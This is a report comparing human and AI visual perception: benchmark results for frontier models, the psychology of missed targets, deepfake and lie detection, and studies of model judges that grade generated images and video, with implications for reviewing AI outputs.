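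### Image tools and newer models

People solve these problems by looking again, so an obvious remedy is to let models zoom, crop and run their own image-processing code. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) notes that counting benchmarks usually show a model a fixed image only once, although methods that refine a count with feedback already do better.

When Zhang and colleagues gave three models a coding environment on ActiveVision, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.5's from 10.6% to 37.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 2.4% to 24.7%. Code helped most with comparisons, where a program can cut out a shape and measure it. Tracing remained difficult, and no model solved any of the five pictures of tangled loops. In one maze, the code labeled a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the model accepted the resulting path even though a glance at the picture would have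 revealed the error.

Tools also raised four models' scores on a 388-question subset of Humanity's Sixth Sense, by between 5 and 21 percentage points. The best result was 59.3%, from GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how many of the four models' failures had each main cause.

| Cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed the decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
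| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misread which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Treated overlap in the picture as alignment in space | 102 | 101 |
| All causes | 944 | 759 |

Errors of overlap hardly changed. Guo and colleagues point out that enlarging a flat image cannot restore the depth it has lost, but people usually judged depth correctly from the same images. The pictures must therefore contain enough cues, such as familiar sizes and the way one object hides another, and the models evidently don't use them well.

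Longer reasoning has helped less with vision than with other tasks. On ActiveVision, moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the highest setting raised its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% and multiplied the cost almost a hundredfold. On Humanity's First Exam, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high improved its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by 3 points on visual ones.

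Newer models have changed the results more. On HumanSightBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of line-tracing questions and 11% of counting questions, while GPT-6 Astra solved 84% and 27.5%. Screening could explain part of that rise if the older model was used in it. On the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra's consistency was 74% and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 90%. Top scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense have risen more slowly. The newer Gemini 4 Argon is first on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%, which is within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra's 53.6%. ActiveVision appears to have no results for GPT-6 or later models, so its 10.6% describes the models of mid-2026.

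### Using these models to judge images

A model that grades generated images or video may have to count the objects a user asked for, check which one is in front and read any lettering. The four benchmarks test these abilities but not grading itself, so they can suggest where such a model is likely to fail but not how often.

The comparison tasks suggest that a judge may pass an image because it cannot detect the fault. GPT-5.5 raised no false alarms, so it would look excellent to a developer who tested it only on images without faults. Test sets for judges therefore need images with known faults, including subtle ones.

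A judge may also report what is likely to be in an image instead of what is there. HumanSightBench includes a picture with the misspelt word "cirto" in a speech bubble. Four models each read it three times and answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", every time. Image generators sometimes misspell words, and a judge that reads the intended word would miss the error. This is a single example, chosen because all four models failed it, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

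Asking a second model would catch only some of these mistakes. In 122 question families in Humanity's First Exam, at least two of the 18 models failed at least one question, and in 83 of those families a single question accounted for at least half of the failures. Fifteen models failed the same variant of one spatial question. Asking the same model again can help even less. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and with four tries per question it solved only 97.9% of the questions at least once.

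Code-writing agents are more accurate than models that only look at the picture, but slow. The best agent on ActiveVision took 14 minutes and cost $7.63 per picture, and it was right half the time. A person took about half a minute, which costs 28 cents at $30 an hour, and was right 96% of the time. For crowded or tangled pictures like these, a human check was cheaper and more accurate than the best agent tested.

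## Where human perception is unreliable

The people who outscored models on pictures of tangled ropes and crowded tables knew exactly what to look for, and every picture contained an answer. People who review AI outputs, X-rays or airport baggage often lack both advantages. They may not expect the fault in front of them, or they may check hundreds of items without faults before a faulty one appears.

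### Unexpected targets

In a 1999 experiment, viewers of a short film counted the passes made by basketball players in white. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the scene, thumped her chest and left after nine seconds. Daniel Simons, one of the experimenters, writes in Noba's *Failures of Awareness* that half the viewers missed her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else.

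Experts are susceptible too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it. The radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, and 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked straight at it.

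The gorilla may have been easier to miss because it was dark and nodules are bright. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews laboratory experiments in which people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one. The pattern reversed for people who tracked the white shapes.

Radiologists can also miss findings that, unlike the gorilla, matter medically. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and the last scan showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of them did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Years of experience did not predict who noticed.

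Aids that direct attention can make people more likely to miss problems. In one simulated operation, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. The 15 who saw outlines of the anatomy drawn over the picture steered more accurately than the 17 who had an ordinary display. But only 1 of the 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17. Software that highlights suspicious parts of an AI system's output could plausibly have the same side effect.

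Telling people what to look for helps a great deal. In routine readings of brain scans, neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients with known lesions. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. A list of possible faults should similarly help a reviewer find the faults on it, but not others.

### Rare targets

People also miss targets they are looking for when those targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other everyday objects in artificial baggage images. When prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North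 America.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The shift in criterion was about as large in professionals as in novices.

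Signal detection theory shows why a higher criterion can be reasonable. The criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × F/M ]

where p is the prevalence, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. Take an observer with a d′ of 3 for whom both errors cost the same. At 50% prevalence the best criterion is 0, and the observer misses 7% of targets. At 1% prevalence it is 1.53, and the observer misses 51%. The higher criterion reduces false alarms so much that only 0.6% of all answers are wrong, compared with 7% if the observer had kept the old one.

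This policy makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but it works very badly when misses matter most. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence returns to 0. Part of the problem, then, is that searchers respond to how often targets appear and not enough to how bad a miss is. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the prevalence effect, which fits this account.

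People can also miss rare targets by giving up the search too early. The leading account includes both a threshold for deciding that an item is a target and a threshold for quitting, and how much each matters may depend on the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses in moving displays to the decision about whether an item is a target.

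Most attempts to reduce the misses have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried measures such as having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. People found more of the rare targets only when short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback were mixed in with the ordinary trials. These bursts also raised false alarms, as a lower criterion for reporting a target would.

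A more recent method is to mix in test items with known answers and tell searchers afterwards whether they were right. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this reduced misses, mainly for the kind of target in the test items. Eye tracking suggested that the test items drew people's attention to the features of those targets but did not change their criterion for reporting a target. A reviewer who practises on planted hand artefacts may therefore get better at finding malformed hands but not much better at finding objects that vanish. Planted items may also add little to a second reader. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

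### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals as their shifts went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having observers watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank clock face in regular steps. They had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

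Signals on a long watch are usually rare, so the effects of rarity and tiredness are hard to separate. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* separated them by having people look for two targets that appeared at different rates. They missed more of the rarer target and were slower to find it. General tiredness should have affected detection of both targets equally, so rarity itself must matter.

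But lapses of attention may explain many of the misses that researchers have attributed to rarity. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, a stricter criterion for reporting a target is partly a sign of inattention, and breaks might help more than instructions to report targets more readily.

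The signals in Mackworth's vigilance experiments vanished at once, whereas a radiologist can keep looking at a scan. A person watching an AI agent act in real time is closer to Mackworth's observers, while someone checking saved outputs can at least look again.

### Changes across an interruption

People usually notice a change in a scene because it causes a flicker of movement that draws the eye. If something hides the movement, they can miss very large changes, an effect psychologists call change blindness. In 1997, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark alternated two versions of a photograph, with an 80-millisecond blank screen between them. When the changed item was not the main interest of the scene, viewers needed 17 alternations on average, or about 11 seconds, to find it. Without the blank, they usually found changes within about a second.

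People can fail to notice that the person they are talking to has been replaced. In 1998, Simons and Levin had an experimenter ask pedestrians for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a different experimenter took the first one's place behind it. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change.

A reviewer who switches between browser tabs to compare two versions of a generated image faces a similar interruption. Showing one version directly after the other in the same position restores the flicker, and a simple program that subtracts one image from the other finds any changed pixel. GPT-5.5 missed every real difference between the paired panels in ActiveVision at medium or higher effort, so a general-purpose model is not a safe substitute for the program.

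### Distances and counts within a range

Frontier models have overtaken people on some judgements of distance. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scene, describes how one object will move and asks about the result. Some questions are about relations, such as which object will be closer to the one that moved. Others ask whether an object will be within a set number of centimetres, or how many objects will be. The table shows accuracy on photographs of real tabletops, with the models at their lowest reasoning effort.

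| Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 87.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Distance thresholds | 71.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| All questions | 77.2% | 88.4% | 85.3% |

The models' lead over people was largest on thresholds, and two participants said that judging centimetres from a single picture felt unnatural. People also had trouble accounting for movement. They were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% of the time when it changed the answer, so they often answered as though nothing had moved.

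The human scores come from 12 volunteers in the researchers' laboratory, who gave 403 answers. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, and the models may have seen the public robot videos the photographs came from. On simulated rooms, people scored 64.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2% at its highest effort. With 120 human answers, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Small open models scored over 76% on these rooms after training on similar ones.

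These results seem to contradict Humanity's Sixth Sense, in which people scored 95% on physical and spatial questions and GPT-6 Astra scored 54%. But the questions are quite different. Those in FlowBench are about defined distances, with the relevant objects marked by coloured dots, while Humanity's Sixth Sense tests whether viewers pick up what a scene only implies. People can also misread depth in a single view. For example, some raters believed that a simulated robot hand had grasped an object when the hand was only in front of it.

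### Deepfake video

A deepfake is a synthetic or manipulated recording meant to pass as real. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 57% on video (margin of error 48% to 67%). The average across video, audio, images and text was 56%. Help such as training with feedback, AI support or exaggerating a fake's distortions raised accuracy to 65%.

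An average like this combines crude fakes with excellent ones. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by mixing fakes from seven recent video generators with fakes from two other collections, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2, which are mostly manipulated or animated faces. An estimated 118 student volunteers judged silent five-second clips of people speaking. The last row of the table comes from *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a separate study of 195 people. The values of d′ and the criterion are calculated from the average percentages, and a positive criterion means a bias towards answering "real".

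| Fakes | Fakes called fake | Real videos called real | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.13 | 0.04 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 79% | 1.39 | 0.11 |

Participants had some ability to tell fake videos from real ones, since they called 52.6% of the fakes fake but only 24% of the real videos. Their d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, so Shykula and colleagues are too pessimistic in describing 52.6% as barely above chance. The criterion was higher for DF26 because the newer fakes gave participants less evidence. The higher criterion does not mean that they became more trusting, because the clips from all three collections came in random order.

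For one generator, LTX 2.3, people were at chance. They labeled as fake 25% of the clips it made from a real first frame, about the same share as for real videos. By contrast, they caught 77% of Grok Imagine 1.0's clips. Three automatic detectors had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.84 on the LTX clips, so those clips contained traces that people could not see. Across all of DF26, though, nine detectors trained on older face manipulations had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70, and the best did no better than the volunteers.

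People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have been fooled. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were less accurate on deepfakes than on real videos but just as confident. Accuracy also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker was the person named and were right on 73% of the fakes. Synthetic faces and cloned voices fool people in much the same way, and accuracy in each case depends on the generator.

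### Lying

People are hardly better than chance at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people judged, without special aids, whether speakers were telling the truth. Participants were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 47% of lies and 61% of true statements, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2. Those who saw the speaker but heard nothing did worse, at close to 50%.

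Professional experience with liars did not make people better at detecting lies. Higher stakes did not make lies easier to detect either, since speakers who were strongly motivated to be believed tended to look deceptive whether or not they were lying. The usual explanation for these poor results is that liars behave almost the same way as honest people, so there is little to perceive.

### When practice produces expertise

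Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the accurate intuitions of firefighters and other professionals. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trustworthy intuition. The situation must contain stable cues to the right answer, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. People can feel just as sure of an intuition when neither condition holds, so confidence alone is not a reason to trust it.

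Radiology shows what trained perception can do when the cues are stable. In studies by Evans, Wolfe and colleagues, radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second could tell abnormal cases from normal ones better than chance, even when they saw only the breast without the tumour. They often could not say where the abnormality was, so the glimpse gave them a general impression but not a diagnosis. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* found that a nodule in a briefly shown chest X-ray drew radiologists' attention to its side even when the nodule was irrelevant to their task, but had no such effect on untrained people. Radiologists were 64% accurate when asked to detect the nodules.

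Lie detection meets neither condition, since the cues are weak and people seldom learn whether they were right. For deepfakes, feedback is easy to provide in training, but the cues change with each new generator. The New York Times reported in June 2026 that Hany Farid, a leading specialist in digital forensics, could no longer pass tests he had made himself, as quoted in 虎嗅网's *全球顶尖深伪专家法里德不再相信自己的眼睛* (2026).

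Expertise at a task also gives limited protection against missing unexpected or rare targets. Experienced police officers in a simulated traffic stop noticed a gun on the dashboard more often than trainees, but a third of them still missed it. People learn the right cues from feedback, but when targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which makes people more reluctant to report anything.

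### Whether laboratory tasks overstate these failures

Some of these experiments probably underestimate what people notice. Inattentional blindness studies usually ask participants whether they noticed anything unusual, and a cautious person may say no even if they did. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this with 25,000 people, each of whom faced a single surprise. In one experiment, a red line appeared and 29% said they had noticed nothing. When these people guessed which side the line had been on, 64% were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants in general were also biased towards saying they had noticed nothing.

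So people take in more than they report, but this does little to help oversight. Those who denied seeing the line had a d′ of only about 0.5 for its position. They also revealed what they knew only because an experimenter told them about the line and asked, which nobody can do for a reviewer when the fault hasn't been found.

The effect of rarity may also be smaller outside the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the criterion shift by about one standard deviation, and many real searchers don't get that feedback. In one face-matching study, people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that researchers left weaker results unpublished.

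Evidence from a working clinic suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms with known answers into radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Ordinary accuracy tests, in which half the items are faulty, can therefore make reviewers look much better than they will be at work, where faults are rare.

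The evidence from practice is weaker for inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues list serious oversights, including a 15-centimetre piece of catheter that stayed in a patient for 12 years despite several scans. But they argue that most medical studies cannot establish inattentional blindness as the cause, because participants may have half expected the object or may have seen several surprises in a row. The cause affects the remedy, since a second reviewer with a different task could catch something the first had no reason to expect, while a tired reviewer may only need a break.

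The table sets out which properties of a task favour human perception and which defeat it.

| Property of the task | Favours people | Defeats people |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | They know which fault to look for | The fault has nothing to do with the task they were given |
| Prevalence | Faults are common | Faults appear in a few per cent of items or fewer |
| Duration | Short sessions with items that stay in view | Long watches for brief signals |
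| Changes | The change happens in plain view | A blank, a cut or a distraction hides the moment of change |
| Type of judgement | What a scene implies, or how its parts are arranged | Distances in centimetres, or counts within a set range |
| Cues | Strong, visible and stable over time | Weak, as in lying, or different for each new generator |
| Feedback in training | Prompt and clear | Late, ambiguous or absent |

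## Learned judges of generated images and video

People's attention lapses during long, repetitive work such as grading thousands of generated clips. A model judge doesn't tire and can grade a clip for a few cents, but models' failures on visual puzzles suggest that such judges will overlook some faults. Several studies from 2026 tested this by comparing judges' scores with human ratings.

### How a judge grades a clip

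Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues (2026), in *EGO2ACT*, gave six video generators a photograph of a scene and a goal, such as packing a toothbrush and a capped tube of toothpaste into a travel case. Each generator had to produce a clip of a hand doing the task, filmed as if by the person doing it. The judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, graded each clip in four steps:

1. It read the goal, looked at the photograph and listed the subgoals, such as opening the case, before it saw the clip.
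2. It received still frames taken at even intervals, 8 for grading the task and 24 for grading the physics. It could also request more frames from any part of the clip.
3. For each subgoal, it answered yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and stopped at the first "no". Three questions covered the task: whether the hand started on the right object, carried out most of the action and achieved the right result. Four covered the physics: whether objects stayed the same objects, whether something visible caused each movement, whether the interaction was possible, and whether its result then stayed put.
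4. A program counted the questions passed for each subgoal, averaged the counts and converted them to a task score T and a physics score P, each out of 100.

The final score is S = √(T × P), so a zero on either scale makes S zero. If a clip completes two of its three subgoals and never attempts the third, T is 67. If the physics is perfect for one completed subgoal but an object suddenly duplicates during the other, P is 50 and S is 58. Unattempted subgoals don't count towards P, so a clip that skips the difficult part can still get a high physics score.

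Three people scored 600 clips, including some real recordings, using the same questions and without knowing which generator had made each clip. Only about 220 clips received at least two ratings, so the human reference for many of the others is one person's opinion.

### Ranking generators and grading single clips

The judge ranked the generators almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. It swapped only Grok Imagine 1.5 and MiniMax H3, which were next to each other in the ranking. But it scored every generator too high.

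| Generator | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 64 | 88 | +24 |
| Kling v3 Pro | 60 | 77 | +17 |
| MiniMax H3 | 55 | 71 | +15 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | 50 | 73 | +23 |
| Wan 2.7 | 44 | 69 | +24 |
| Cosmos 3 | 4 | 14 | +10 |

Across all 600 clips, the judge's physics scores were 24 points too high on average and its task scores 8 points too high. A developer who accepted any generator the judge scored above 70 would have accepted four of the six, although people scored none of them above 64.

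The judge was also much less reliable on single clips. Its final scores correlated with people's at 0.69 and were off by 22 points on average, while one person's ratings correlated with the other raters' at 0.76 and were off by 15.5 points. The judge's correlation fell to 0.48 without Cosmos 3, because that generator's clips were so poor that they were easy to tell from the rest.

A judge can rank generators well and grade clips badly because averaging removes many of its errors. Its score for a clip can be written as

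J = H + b + e

where H is the score people would give, b is the amount by which the judge overscores everything, and e is an error that varies from clip to clip. When a developer compares two generators, b cancels out. If e has a standard deviation of σ and is independent between clips, its average over n clips has a standard deviation of only σ/√n.

Suppose σ is 20 points, roughly what the study's figures imply. If people would score two clips 10 points apart, the judge picks the better one about 64% of the time. If two generators' averages are 10 points apart and the judge grades 75 clips from each, as in this study, it picks the better generator more than 99% of the time.

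This works only if the judge overscores all generators by about the same amount. It overscored Grok Imagine by 8 points more than MiniMax, which is why it ranked the two in the wrong order. Unless that difference is just chance, grading more clips won't correct the order. An older evaluator, VideoScore, made a far larger error of this kind. On the scale closest to the physics score, it gave Cosmos 3 an average of 93 out of 100, while people gave it 5.

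Running the judge repeatedly on the same clip would help only a little. Its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Averaging many runs would remove this variation but reduce an error of 20 points only to about 17, because the judge makes many of the same mistakes each time.

Irawan and colleagues therefore recommend their judge for comparing generators and screening large numbers of clips, but not for verdicts on single clips. Even when screening, a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring clips as training data will also tend to keep clips with faults the judge missed.

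### Impossible events that judges miss

The judge overscored the physics of generated clips, which often contain physical faults, probably because it missed those faults. General leniency doesn't explain the high scores, since in real recordings of people deliberately failing the tasks, the judge gave the physics about 92 points and human raters gave it 94.

The researchers tested this by editing 30 real recordings in three ways. They cut out 1.5 seconds, swapped two neighbouring 1.5-second stretches, or overlaid a faint earlier frame for two seconds so that objects appeared doubled. The judge lowered its physics score for 55% of the recordings with doubled objects, but for only 7% of those with a cut and 10% of those with a swap. It never lowered the score of an unedited copy. The judge sees only 24 frames from a whole clip, so a brief cut can look like the normal gap between two frames.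 People did not take this test, so the results don't show how many of the edits a viewer would notice.

In *GTASA*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) tested three frontier models on more obvious faults, such as a person turning into someone else. The researchers made scenes with several actors in a modified video game and gave descriptions of the same scenes to two video generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.2. Graduate students marked a clip invalid if people or objects appeared, vanished or transformed without a plausible explanation. The students accepted 69% of the game clips, 18% of Veo's and 13% of Wan's.

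The models received the same instructions for 94 clips that at least two students had judged and on which all the students agreed. The counts in the table follow from the accuracy, precision and recall given in the paper.

| Judge | Invalid clips flagged (of 49) | Valid clips flagged (of 45) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 48 | 40 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 6 | 55% |
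| Majority vote | 21 | 11 | 59% |

The models have almost the same accuracy but make opposite errors. GPT-5.2 Pro rejected nearly every clip, while Gemini and Claude passed most clips and missed at least two-thirds of the invalid ones. A developer who saw only the accuracy figures would not know about this difference. Cudlenco and colleagues describe impossible events as blind spots for current models. That fits Gemini and Claude, but GPT-5.2 Pro's main problem was that it rejected clips too readily, including 40 of the 45 valid ones.

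With 94 clips, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Neither the individual judges nor their majority vote did clearly better than always answering "invalid", which would be right 52% of the time. A judge could probably have done better by looking only at visual style, not at the events. Given the students' overall acceptance rates, calling all the game footage valid and everything else invalid would be right about three-quarters of the time.

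The students count as right on all 94 clips because their agreement defined the correct answers. In the wider study, their judgements of the same clip matched 76% of the time, so people also find some clips difficult. But the models did poorly even on clips that everyone agreed on. When asked to describe invalid clips, the models tended to leave out the impossible events and describe a coherent scene.

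Newer models may do better. The newest judges in this section's studies are Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at tracing lines in pictures.

### Still images

Judges come closer to matching people on still images, where they cannot miss an event that happens between two frames. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) collected images from 14 generators and editing systems. Three people rated each image on four scales, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older judge than those above, rated the images on the same scales.

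The table shows how well a single person's ratings and the judge's ratings each correlated with the average of two other people's ratings. The last column shows how far the judge's ratings were above or below people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scale | One person | Judge | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Visual appeal | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
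| Coherence of the content | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from artefacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

The judge agreed with the raters at least as well as another person did on every scale except artefacts, which included unreadable text, glitches along edges and misaligned layouts. Artefacts were also the only faults it treated more leniently than people did. But the gap in agreement was small. When ordering pairs of images by artefacts, one person matched the other raters 76% of the time and the judge matched them 75% of the time.

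The judge agreed less with people about images from the best generator, GPT-Image-1. For images made from text alone, the rank correlation between the judge's overall scores and people's was 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, compared with 0.79 for SDXL, an older generator. People rated most of GPT-Image-1's images highly, so the judge had smaller differences in quality to detect. The raters also agreed less with each other about these images. A judge that works well on a weak generator may therefore be of little use for choosing among the outputs of a strong one.

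The raters also marked the objects or regions that lowered their ratings. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues conclude that people are still needed to locate faults, but their judge returned only scores, so the study doesn't show whether the judge could have located them.

Detecting some of the faults they describe doesn't require a judge's perception. Editing systems sometimes returned the original picture unchanged, which a program can detect by comparing pixels. Generated receipts had totals that didn't match the listed prices, which a program could check once it had read the numbers. Other faults, such as a missing shadow or a distorted hand, are harder to check with a simple rule.

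### Asking about specific faults

A judge's accuracy depends partly on the question it is asked. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on eight frames from each of 439 generated robot clips. One question asked the models to rate how physically plausible the clip was. Another asked them to count only specific errors, such as objects passing through each other, vanishing, floating or moving with nothing touching them. It also told the models to ignore whether the robot completed the task and how much it moved.

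The table gives AUCs on the 320 clips whose prompts matched the starting picture. The last column adds movement measurements from ordinary video-analysis software, such as how many tracked points disappear in the middle of the picture.

| Judge | General question | Specific errors | Specific errors plus measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
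| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Average of all ten | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

When the question was general, the average judge was close to guessing. The specific question helped eight of the ten models, and Qwen3-VL-32B reached the highest AUC. This resembles the result for speech, where Gemini 3.5 Flash responded to wrong sounds and misplaced stress only when the prompt named such errors. The specific question also helped outside robotics, raising Qwen3-VL-32B's AUC from 0.65 to 0.72 on 926 clips from another benchmark, VideoPhy-2.

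The same wording doesn't help every judge. It didn't improve Mistral's score and slightly lowered Gemma's, so a developer would need to test each new question on clips that people have already rated.

The measurements improved the best judges' plausibility scores only slightly. They helped more with detecting whether a clip contained any violation, raising the average judge's AUC from 0.58 to 0.72. The measurements alone reached 0.70, so they accounted for most of the combined performance.

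Judges were worse at naming a fault than at detecting one. When a clip had a fault, the average judge could hardly tell which type it was, except for faults in how liquids behaved. This is partly because two-thirds of the faulty clips had more than one type of fault. Developers should therefore be careful about using a judge's stated reason to decide what to fix.

A clip can also look natural without matching its prompt. For 30 of the prompts, the researchers kept the starting picture but described a property it didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses. People rated 47 of the resulting clips as plausible, but 34 of those didn't match the description, often because the tea poured like water or the robot barely moved. The average judge had an AUC of only 0.57 for whether a clip matched the described property, even though its prompt included what should happen.

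Milkey and colleagues also tried a rule that gave each of these clips its generator's average human rating. The rule had an AUC of 0.72 for plausibility, compared with 0.71 for their full system of ten judges and measurements. The rule cannot tell apart two clips from the same generator, whereas the full system had an AUC of 0.67 when comparing only clips from the same generator. A judge can appear skilled on clips from several generators largely because it recognises which generators are good or bad, so a test of single-clip grading should also compare clips within each generator. Only one member of the research team rated each clip, so the study cannot show how close these scores are to the best possible agreement with people.

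The order of the questions can matter as well as their content. Irawan and colleagues also had Gemini 3.7 Flash grade each clip in a single step with a shortened rubric. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.32, compared with 0.69 for the full procedure. The full procedure also used many more calls to the model, so the structure of the questions may not explain the whole improvement.

Another test removed the rule that the judge stops at the first "no". When the judge answered every question, its scores rose by another 7 points and their correlation with people's scores fell from 0.69 to 0.65. Without the rule, a clip in which a cup vanishes can still earn points because a later part of the movement looks fine. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered the correlation more, to 0.61.

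### Detectors that measure the fault

For some faults, a specialised detector can replace the judge. Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorM*, built two for generated videos of robots. The first, KIVA, relies on the fact that a robot's rigid parts cannot change length. A network trained on real recordings estimates the three-dimensional position of each joint in every frame. The detector then computes

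r = max | ‖Pₐ − P_b‖ − Lₐb |

where Pₐ and P_b are the estimated positions of two joints connected by a rigid part, Lₐb is the known length of that part, and the maximum is over all such pairs. A large r means that some part of the robot has stretched or shrunk. KIVA also measures sudden jerks, and compares both values with those from real recordings, because the network's estimates are never exact.

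The second detector, RIGIS, handles videos that show the same scene from several cameras. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and checks whether the views fit together and whether cameras that should be fixed appear to move.

The researchers compared both detectors with four model judges: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. On 291 clips from a single camera, KIVA's agreement with people about physical faults was 73.5%, compared with 58.4% for the best judge. On 300 clips with several views, RIGIS had a rank correlation of 0.75 with people's consistency ratings, compared with 0.33 for the best judge.

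KIVA had an advantage because the researchers used human labels to set its cut-off for each type of robot. Both detectors also need information that a general-purpose judge doesn't, such as the robot's dimensions or a fixed arrangement of cameras. They are therefore practical for a robotics company that knows its own equipment, but not for checking arbitrary videos from the internet.

Even on robot videos, the detectors cover only some of the faults. They don't check contact between objects or how soft materials behave. A video in which a cup rises before the gripper touches it could pass both tests, so a developer would still need a learned judge or a person to catch the fault.

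## Why learned evaluators miss what people perceive

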